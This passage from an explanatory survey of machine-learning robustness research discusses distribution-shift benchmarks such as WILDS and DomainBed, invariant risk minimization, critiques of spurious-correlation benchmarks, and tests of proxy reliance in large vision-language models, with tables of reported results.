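A network can do worse on new data simply because the new data are harder. In GlobalWheat, a network has to locate the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. A network trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on fields elsewhere, an apparent gap of 26 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are hard for any network to tell apart.

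Koh and colleagues therefore argue that both figures should come from the test distribution. Ideally, a second network would be trained only on data like the test data, with as many examples as the first network had, and both would be scored on the same test set. Labelled data from the test domains are usually too scarce for that, so on GlobalWheat they replaced some of the original training images with half of the test images. On the other half, the network trained on this mix scored 63.3% and the original network scored 49.6%. The shift explains about 14 points of the drop, and roughly half of the apparent gap came from harder images. This method may slightly understate the shift's effect, because the second network has to fit both kinds of field.

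On FMoW, the same correction reduced the gap from 26.0 points to 16.3. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into training. This raised accuracy on the remaining nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the fifth hospital's slides are not inherently unusually hard. For iWildCam, they compared training cameras with test cameras directly, because they had assigned the many cameras at random and expected the two sets to be about equally difficult.

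The next table gives the results for ERM. Figures are percentages or scores out of 100, except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

| Dataset | Task | Scored on | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in tissue | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 |
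| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of molecules | New molecular structures | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Location of wheat heads | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | Land use | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area | New countries, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | Star rating of a review | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
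| Py150 | Next token in code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The largest gap, 36 points on CivilComments, is also one of the least controlled. It compares the worst group with the average over all comments, and the groups were too small to train a separate network on each. Some of the gap may arise because human annotators disagree more often about comments in the worst group.

### Real shifts that caused no drop

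WILDS included only shifts that caused a large drop in performance, so the table cannot show how often real shifts do harm. Koh and colleagues also describe candidates they left out. One used photographs taken from cars, and a network had to identify which of nine kinds of object were present. A network trained on New York images scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Another, trained on a mixture of day and night images, did slightly better on images without daylight than on the mixture. On Amazon reviews, a network trained on the years up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on any later year than one trained on the later years.

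A third candidate dataset had large performance differences between groups, but the shift did not cause them. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by police in New York had a weapon. At a threshold that found 60% of the weapons, 36% of flagged white pedestrians had a weapon, compared with about 13% of flagged Black pedestrians. Training on Black pedestrians alone did not raise the 13% figure. Koh and colleagues conclude that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Group DRO would be unlikely to help here, since even a model trained only on the worst group does no better on it.

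### Looking for what stays the same

Koh and colleagues compared ERM with three methods that use the domain labels. Group DRO treats each domain as a group, and the other two methods add a penalty to the average loss. CORAL, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features. The aim is for the features to have similar statistics whichever hospital or camera the image came from.

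Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead requires the relation between the features and the label to stay the same. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain this in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) with photographs of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the animal's shape indicates a cow equally well everywhere. ERM pools the photographs, which discards the information that one link varies and the other doesn't.

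IRM divides a model into a part Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w on top. It then looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize R_e(w∘Φ) in each environment e

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e. This problem is very hard to solve directly, because checking each candidate Φ means solving another optimization problem in every environment. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and measures whether any environment would benefit from a slightly different multiplier:

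minimize over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

A small example from the paper shows what the penalty does. The task is to predict a number Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Because X₂ follows Y closely, ordinary regression gives it a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If X₂ later takes values unrelated to Y, this model's error has no upper limit.

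A model that predicts Y as cX₂ fits best at c = 20/21 in the first environment and c = 40/41 in the second. No single c is best in both, so rescaling the prediction would improve the fit in at least one environment, and the penalty is positive. Predicting Y = X₁ is the best use of X₁ in both environments, so it has no penalty. The only other weighted sum of X₁ and X₂ with no penalty is the one that always predicts zero.

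Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example to criticize methods that match the distribution of features. X₁ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a method that requires identical distributions would discard X₁, the feature it should keep. Training for the worst environment would not help either, because its solution also minimizes some fixed weighted average of the environments' losses, and minimizing any such average still gives X₂ a large coefficient.

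### Results of the specialized methods

The table gives each method's performance after the shift, in the same units as before. The ERM figure for GlobalWheat differs slightly because it covers the whole test set.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
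| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Apart from a small gain for CORAL on iWildCam, the only improvements were on CivilComments, and balanced sampling explains most of them. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often, without using information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. The implementations of CORAL and IRM also sampled their groups equally, and neither clearly did better than equal sampling alone, which scored 66.2% with the same groups.

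Balancing the labels left error rates uneven across identities. A group DRO model that balanced only the two labels flagged as toxic 28% of the harmless comments that mentioned Black people, compared with 7% of those that mentioned Christians. When Koh and colleagues defined groups by whether a comment mentioned Black people, accuracy rose slightly on comments that did, but fell on some others, such as harmless comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

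The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialized methods, because Koh and colleagues chose most training settings for ERM and reused them for the others. For CORAL and IRM, they tuned only the strength of the penalty. Even so, on most datasets the weakest penalty they tried, which made the method most like ERM, performed best on the validation data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had similarly concluded five months earlier that carefully implemented ERM performs as well as the best specialized methods. Their test suite, DomainBed, compared ERM with eight alternatives, including CORAL, IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one domain, such as sketches, and trained on the rest. To tune every method equally, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. They repeated the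 whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

Their ERM networks also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, they reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. This is weaker evidence, because they used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS and altered the training images at random. The older methods might have gained as much from the same changes.

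Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who has no data from the new domain cannot tune on it, but some earlier papers did not say how they chose their settings and may have used the test data. It is still unclear which data is best to tune on instead. According to Koh and colleagues, validation data from the training domains worked better in DomainBed, while validation data from separate domains worked as well or better in WILDS. This may be because WILDS usually has many more domains than DomainBed.

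### Why IRM fell short

Theory partly explains IRM's poor results. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that IRM's main guarantee requires linear features, a linear classifier and sufficiently diverse training environments. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover neural networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRM can miss natural invariances even in simple problems, that it can then do worse than ERM, and that it is fragile when estimates come from limited samples. This fragility may be relevant to iWildCam, where some cameras took very few photographs. Koh and colleagues suspect that the usual estimate of IRM's penalty is biased for such small domains.

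Invariant learning can still be useful, since it did far better than ERM on Creager and colleagues' coloured digits, which had only one obvious proxy. In a dataset with hundreds of cameras, many things change at once, so it is much harder to tell from samples which relations are stable.

### Adding unlabelled data

Hospitals and camera networks collect far more images than anyone labels. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, often from the test domains. They left the labelled data unchanged so that new results would be comparable with old ones.

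They tested three ways of using the extra data. Methods such as CORAL match the features of labelled and unlabelled examples. Self-training methods such as Noisy Student have a network label the unlabelled examples and then train on those labels. Self-supervised methods first train a network on a task that needs no labels. SwAV, for instance, trains a network to assign altered versions of the same image to the same cluster. The table shows performance after the shift on three image datasets. All rows except the first include data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images.

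| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| ERM | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV, then ERM | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 |
| ERM with labels for the extra data | 44.0 | – | 58.7 |

On Camelyon17, augmentation alone raised accuracy by 11 points, probably because it varied the images' colours much as different stains do. SwAV brought accuracy at the new hospital close to the 92.3% that the same networks reached at the old ones. No method beat ERM on wheat, poverty, molecules or iWildCam, where the unlabelled photographs came from yet other cameras, and none made a clear difference on the two text datasets. The last row shows that the extra images contained much useful information that the methods failed to extract without labels.

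Most of these methods did beat ERM when Sagawa and colleagues trained them on photographs and tested them on sketches, a standard task in earlier research. Success on an artificial shift again did not predict success on real ones, which supports the reason for building WILDS.

### Larger pretrained networks and current results

Many of the networks in these studies were pretrained on ImageNet or large text collections, and they still lost accuracy after the shift. Later work mostly started from larger models, especially CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP does poorly on iWildCam and FMoW without further training but improves substantially with it.

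Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a collection of published results, lists a best iWildCam score of 46.0, from FLYP, a 2022 method that continues CLIP's image-and-caption training on the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large network scored 41.4, so a bigger pretrained model gained about ten points over the original ERM result without any special treatment of domains. These gains don't mean the gap has closed, because better networks usually also improve on the training cameras, so the original score of 47.0 is no longer the right comparison.

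Smaller versions of CLIP gain less. *Proposal2Adapter* (November 2026) reported 35.2 on iWildCam for ordinary fine-tuning of a smaller CLIP model, and 39.2 for a method that adjusts the network to each new camera using a few images from it. On FMoW, the same method reached 59.0% overall and 46.5% in the worst region, where a rival method, DA-MergeLoRA, did better. The worst-region result is well above the 32.3% of 2020, but accuracy remains uneven across regions. *Wild-Time* (2022) added seven more datasets for studying change over time.

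Camelyon17 is the WILDS dataset closest to being solved. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 95.4% for a self-supervised network and 92.1% for ERM with augmentation designed for the task. The first is above the 93.2% that Koh and colleagues measured at the training hospitals, and the second is just below it. The ERM result required knowing what differs between hospitals, but it did not require a new training objective.

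Pretraining on medical images does not remove these differences by itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined Phikon-v2, a large model trained on tissue slides, using lymph node images from five Dutch medical centres. The researchers grouped the images by the model's features and measured how well the groups matched the medical centre and the tumour label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.46 with the medical centre and 0.00 with whether the tissue contained a tumour. After fine-tuning for robustness, the groups followed the tumour label instead, with an agreement of 0.67. A tumour detector built on the original features might still work at a new hospital, because its last layer could give little weight to the features that identify the hospital, but a developer would need data from several hospitals to find out.

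## Do the benchmarks measure reliance on spurious features?

A method's score on Waterbirds or WILDS is useful to a developer only if it indicates how much the method would reduce reliance on proxies on other data. Critics have found that the benchmarks rank methods differently and that most contain a single known proxy, while real data often contain several. They also found that in many test sets, using a proxy does not lower a model's average accuracy.

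### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

If two benchmarks both measure resistance to spurious correlations, methods that do well on one should do well on the other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun tested this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published worst-group accuracies from Yang and colleagues' large comparison of methods. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object, plant and animal in six contexts, such as grass, rock and dim light. Deep feature reweighting, the last-layer method described earlier, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on the two datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the disagreement is not due to one of them having become too easy.

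This may be partly because the two datasets contain different problems. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from three other kinds of shift: rare labels, rare attributes (such as an unusual background), and attributes that are missing from training altogether. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, rare labels and rare attributes. In NICO++, some groups have no training images, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence. When group labels were unavailable, the methods in the comparison improved on ERM only for spurious correlations and rare labels. A poor result on NICO++ may therefore be weak evidence of how a method handles a proxy.

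Yang and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy trades off against other measures, including precision, the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are correct. For example, a model can label more blond men correctly by calling more people blond, but it will then mislabel more people with dark hair. A benchmark that reports only worst-group accuracy doesn't show this drop in precision.

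### Testing the benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- A model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should rank methods most like those benchmarks in which the spurious correlation adds a similar amount of difficulty.

The last requirement needs a measure of that difficulty. They compare the probabilities that an ERM network and a group-reweighted one assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

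K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ERM network) ]

A high K means that discouraging use of the proxy helps a lot. K rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, which had the same K as the original. As a control, they built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, in which the region is too hard for a network to recognize and use.

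The table gives their results, with spreads as standard deviations in percentage points. Agreement is higher when a benchmark's rankings more closely match those of benchmarks with a similar K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
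| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals and plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG failed all three requirements, while MultiNLI and the animals and plants failed only the last. Waterbirds did well, even though it contains unrealistic images such as puffins in bamboo forests. The result for MultiNLI matters because group DRO beat simple balancing most clearly on that dataset. But the result is doubtful, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun appear to have judged MultiNLI largely by comparing it with image datasets, despite warning that K cannot be compared between an image network and a language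 model.

They advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the developer's own. On five datasets, the recommended method beat the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks, and on one it tied. But most of the gains were small, and the recommended method lost by 7.7 points on MetaShift, so it did about half a point worse on average over all eight datasets. Choosing the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks seems at least as safe. By that measure, the best choice is sampling the groups equally, which is one of a few fairly simple methods, including reweighting and group DRO, that did consistently well across benchmarks.

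They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, regardless of its score, because it treats gender as a binary attribute that annotators can identify from a face.

### More than one proxy

Waterbirds has two classes and one proxy, which researchers already know about. A method can also rely on the network learning that proxy early, as JTT does. Li and colleagues studied several proxies in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). In their UrbanCars dataset, the task is to classify the type of car, and both the background and a second object in the scene are proxies. They found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

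To see why this can happen, suppose that the background and the object each match the label in 95% of images, independently of each other. If a developer balances the data by background alone, the background no longer predicts the label, but the object still does 95% of the time. The network may then rely more on the object. Balancing by both requires eight groups instead of four, and only 0.25% of images have both proxies mismatched with the label. In a training set the size of Waterbirds, that is 12 images, or about six for each label.

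Models may also rely on proxies that nobody has thought to label. ImageNet had been one of the most closely studied datasets in machine learning for over a decade when Li and colleagues discovered that networks trained on it treat a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. They tested this by adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's validation images, creating a test set they call ImageNet-W. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average across models, and from 76.1% to 49.4% for ResNet-50, the network used in most Waterbirds experiments.

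*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) combines spurious correlations with new test environments. Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but test models on the same kinds of scene as in training. FMoW tests models on later years but doesn't reverse the correlations in its training data. Coloured digits do both, but they are far simpler than photographs. Spawrious also includes many-to-many correlations, in which a set of classes shares a set of backgrounds. If two classes both appear on beaches and in forests during training, the background narrows down the answer without determining it. Rebalancing a single pair of labels and backgrounds would not remove this correlation.

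Joshi and colleagues also released a more realistic dataset in 2023. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun report that Joshi's team found ERM can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning, much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in DomainBed. So a harder benchmark does not necessarily favour the specialized methods.

### Accuracy on the line

A more basic objection concerns tests such as those in WILDS and DomainBed, where the new data come from another hospital, camera or style of picture. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models' accuracy on held-out data from the training sources (in-distribution accuracy) with their accuracy on such new data (out-of-distribution accuracy). Models that did better in distribution also did better out of distribution on variants of two standard image collections, on a synthetic task, and on FMoW and iWildCam from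 WILDS.

The name comes from a graph in which each model is a point. The points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are put through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Formally, there is a constant a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model,

| Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) | ≤ ε

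If a is positive the line slopes upward, and if a is negative it slopes downward.

Researchers kept finding that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, which seemed to show that harmful spurious correlations are rare. If models differed mainly in how much they used a proxy that fails on the new data, the ones that used it most would be the best in distribution and the worst out of distribution. ERM also kept matching the methods designed to remove proxies. The practical advice was therefore to improve ordinary accuracy and expect robustness to improve with it.

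That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The line describes how models rank but doesn't measure how far their scores drop under a shift. Models follow it on both FMoW and iWildCam, even though ERM's scores there fell by about 16 points. If every model relied on a proxy to the same degree, the better ones would still score higher both with and without the shift.

### When a shift exposes the proxy

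*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line reflects the choice of test data. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. According to a workshop paper by the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), the main condition is that the proxy's correlation with the label either reverses in the new data or becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

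For example, suppose a bird's appearance lets a network identify it correctly in 90% of images, the background matches the label in 95% of training images, and the two kinds of error are independent. When the two clues conflict, the background is more often right, so the model that is most accurate on the training data always follows the background. The table compares three models that follow the background in none, half or all of the conflicts. It shows their accuracy, in percent, as the share of images with a matching background changes.

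| Conflicts in which model follows background | 95% match (training) | 92% match | 50% match | 5% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Half | 92.5 | 91 | 70 | 47.5 |
| All | 95 | 92 | 50 | 5 |

If the match falls only to 92%, the model that relies most on the background is still the most accurate, and the three models show accuracy on the line. The order reverses only when the match falls below 90%, where the background becomes less reliable than the bird's appearance. A test with a 92% match would therefore give higher scores to models that rely more on the background, even though it was meant to detect that reliance.

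Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such benchmarks misspecified. They audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. These include many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article about the paper. The article contrasts them with collapsed-lung detection, where a model that relies on the chest tube would miss untreated patients.

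A misspecified benchmark can still be a good guide to performance. If the proxy is still useful at the next hospital, a developer who wants the most accurate detector should choose the model that uses it. Researchers go wrong when they treat the benchmark score as evidence that a model has learned the intended feature, or that a method for removing proxies is unnecessary.

Misspecification also does not fully explain why the specialized methods have done so poorly. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and then reversed them in the test environment. The specialized methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

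### Finding subsets where the line reverses

In the example above, a 92% match hides the problem only because the test averages over all images. On the 8% with a mismatched background, the model that always follows the background gets every answer wrong. Waterbirds avoids this by reporting accuracy for each group, but for most new hospitals or cameras nobody knows what the groups are. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a procedure called OODSelect to find such subsets without group labels:

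1. Train many different models on the same training data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each of the new examples correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their in-distribution accuracy.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

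There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The procedure therefore gives each example a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

minimize over s: correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on weighted examples) + λ · (S − Σ s)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final check. They counted the line as reversed if the correlation was −0.3 or below. The next table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset.

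| Dataset and source of new examples | Models trained | New examples | Largest subset with reversed line | Share of new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, another hospital system | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, other identities | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects), another photo collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
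| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife), another camera | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects), sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was about 0.85 across all the X-rays. On the subset of 55,000 it was negative, at −0.60 in the paper's main text and −0.46 in its appendix, and on a subset of 30,000 it reached −0.99. Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and those used for the check came from different architecture families. So the better models tend to fail more often on these examples, and the pattern is not an accident of which models the researchers trained.

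A large subset can reverse the ranking of two models even if the stronger model does worse on only a few of its images, so the X-ray result does not mean that a proxy does harm in 77% of the images. Suppose that two models are tested on 100 images. The stronger model alone is right on 30, the weaker alone is right on 10, and they agree on the other 60. Removing 21 of the 30 leaves 79 images, on which the weaker model is ahead by 10 to 9. The ranking is then reversed on 79% of the images, although the stronger model did worse on only 10 of them.

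Mislabelled examples could also contribute to the reversal. A better model gives the true answer more often, which the test counts as an error when the label is wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was generally near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often. But on the 1,000 hardest X-rays and all the smaller sets it was exactly 0.00, which suggests that nearly every model failed on them, leaving no differences to correlate. On the hardest 5,000 to 10,000 it was around −0.4. Label errors could therefore still have caused some of the reversal.

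Knowing what the selected examples have in common would be better evidence for a proxy. In the wildlife photographs, the examples left out of the subset resembled the training data, such as bobcats in the centre of a daylight picture, while the selected ones included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images. In the X-rays, a category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The frequency of support devices, which include chest tubes, also differed significantly. The researchers used language and vision models to describe the differences in the other image datasets, but the descriptions were inconsistent and some made little sense. Nobody has identified the feature responsible in the tissue slides.

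Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. One view, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues associate with a 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the new data as a whole. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a link between occupation and gender may hold in both the training and the test data because both reflect the same society. A model that uses this link will score well on average but fail people who do not fit the pattern.

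### Which tests pass

A sound test of reliance on a proxy needs either new data in which the proxy misleads more often than the core feature does, or separate scores for the examples where the proxy misleads. Coloured digits meet the first, stricter condition because the link between colour and label reverses in the test environment. The difficulty of the test also depends on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a fourth environment to the usual three and tested models on each environment after training on the others. When colour in the added environment had the same link to the label as in most of the others, models still did far worse on the reversed environment than on a typical one. When the added environment was also reversed, most of that gap disappeared. A benchmark is therefore a much easier test if its training data include a reversed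 environment.

Waterbirds also passes, but only for the one proxy it contains, because its test backgrounds are balanced and it scores every group separately. CelebA's test images are about as skewed as its training images, so it needs the group scores to pass. Neither dataset tests whether a method copes with a second proxy or a new environment. CivilComments passes on its worst-group score but not on its average accuracy, because models' average accuracies in and out of distribution are almost perfectly correlated.

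Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that only a few datasets with naturally occurring shifts were well specified. They recommend looking for events that change a correlation from outside, such as a pandemic. Researchers can also use existing data through the public OODSelect subsets. The OODSelect paper suggests running the same search on any new benchmark, though the search requires hundreds or thousands of trained models per dataset and may find little. For PACS, one of the most widely used datasets in domain generalization, the paper warns that the selected set may be too small and noisy to be informative.

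## Do large pretrained models still rely on spurious features?

The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land. Pretraining on a large share of the pictures on the web presumably includes many thousands of them, so a pretrained model might have learned that the background does not determine the bird. In tests from 2025 and 2026, larger and newer models often relied less on cues like the background, but they still made many errors on pictures where the usual association did not hold.

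### The argument from scale

The argument for scale is that most proxies fail somewhere in a large, varied dataset, so a model that predicts nearly all of it correctly must use features that hold more generally. Kasetty and colleagues' compression theory partly supports this, since it predicts that with enough data a model will learn a reliable core feature rather than a proxy with exceptions. Broad training data should also leave fewer situations that are new to the model.

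Some alignment researchers reply that more data does not help when the relevant cause is missing from it. Suppose a dataset records what people wear and buy, but not the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. In a town where 80% of the days when people wear shorts are sunny, people in shorts buy ice cream 74% of the time. In a town where only 30% of those days are sunny, the figure is 34%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both towns, without knowing which is which, wrongly predicts 54% for both, however many records they provide.

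Labelling the towns would correct the predictions, but not every decision based on them. A model that recommended shorts to increase ice cream sales would fail, because wearing shorts doesn't make people buy ice cream. The critics therefore worry most about models that learn to predict a fixed dataset and then act in the world, since their actions can create situations the data did not contain.

The argument is weaker for prediction alone. A long document usually contains other clues to the weather, such as the month or the place, so a large model can often infer the missing cause. The critics also accept that a model may learn about causes from text, and they leave open whether further training can correct what it learned from prediction.

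### Finding proxies in image-and-text models

Nobody can list all the proxies in web-scale training data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes:

1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o selected 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and human annotators accepted 194 of them.
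3. For each accepted error, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the feature.

In one example, a model calls the weather rainy because of an umbrella, although the picture shows sunlight. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 15 models tested. The last column gives accuracy on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

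| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than chance on the original pictures, but the researchers had selected those pictures because GPT-4o failed on them. The 124 cases make up about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, though the strict selection probably missed others. The results show that models from several companies rely on some of the same proxies, but not how often those proxies cause errors in ordinary use.

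*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes a similar criticism of CounterAnimals, an earlier test of whether models rely on backgrounds. CounterAnimals divides pictures into easy and hard by how accurately CLIP, the image-and-caption model, classifies them. But a picture can be hard for reasons other than its background, as when a model mistakes a jaguar for a cheetah. Yang and colleagues' method also needs questions with known answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) proposes a way to find and name unexpected associations without specifying a classification task.

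Warning the models helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%.

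Yang and colleagues suggest that models depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary performance. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have taught a new shortcut. The most obvious cue suggested the wrong answer in every generated training picture, so a model could have learned to avoid obvious answers. When another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was fine-tuned on the original pictures instead, its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% and did not fall on ordinary questions. Each test set had only about 25 original pictures, so these figures are rough.

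### Pictures that contradict expectations

Editing a picture gives a more controlled test. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed one detail of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo, and asked five leading models to count the legs or stripes. The models had answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the full set of edited pictures and related visual puzzles, their average accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones prior knowledge would suggest.

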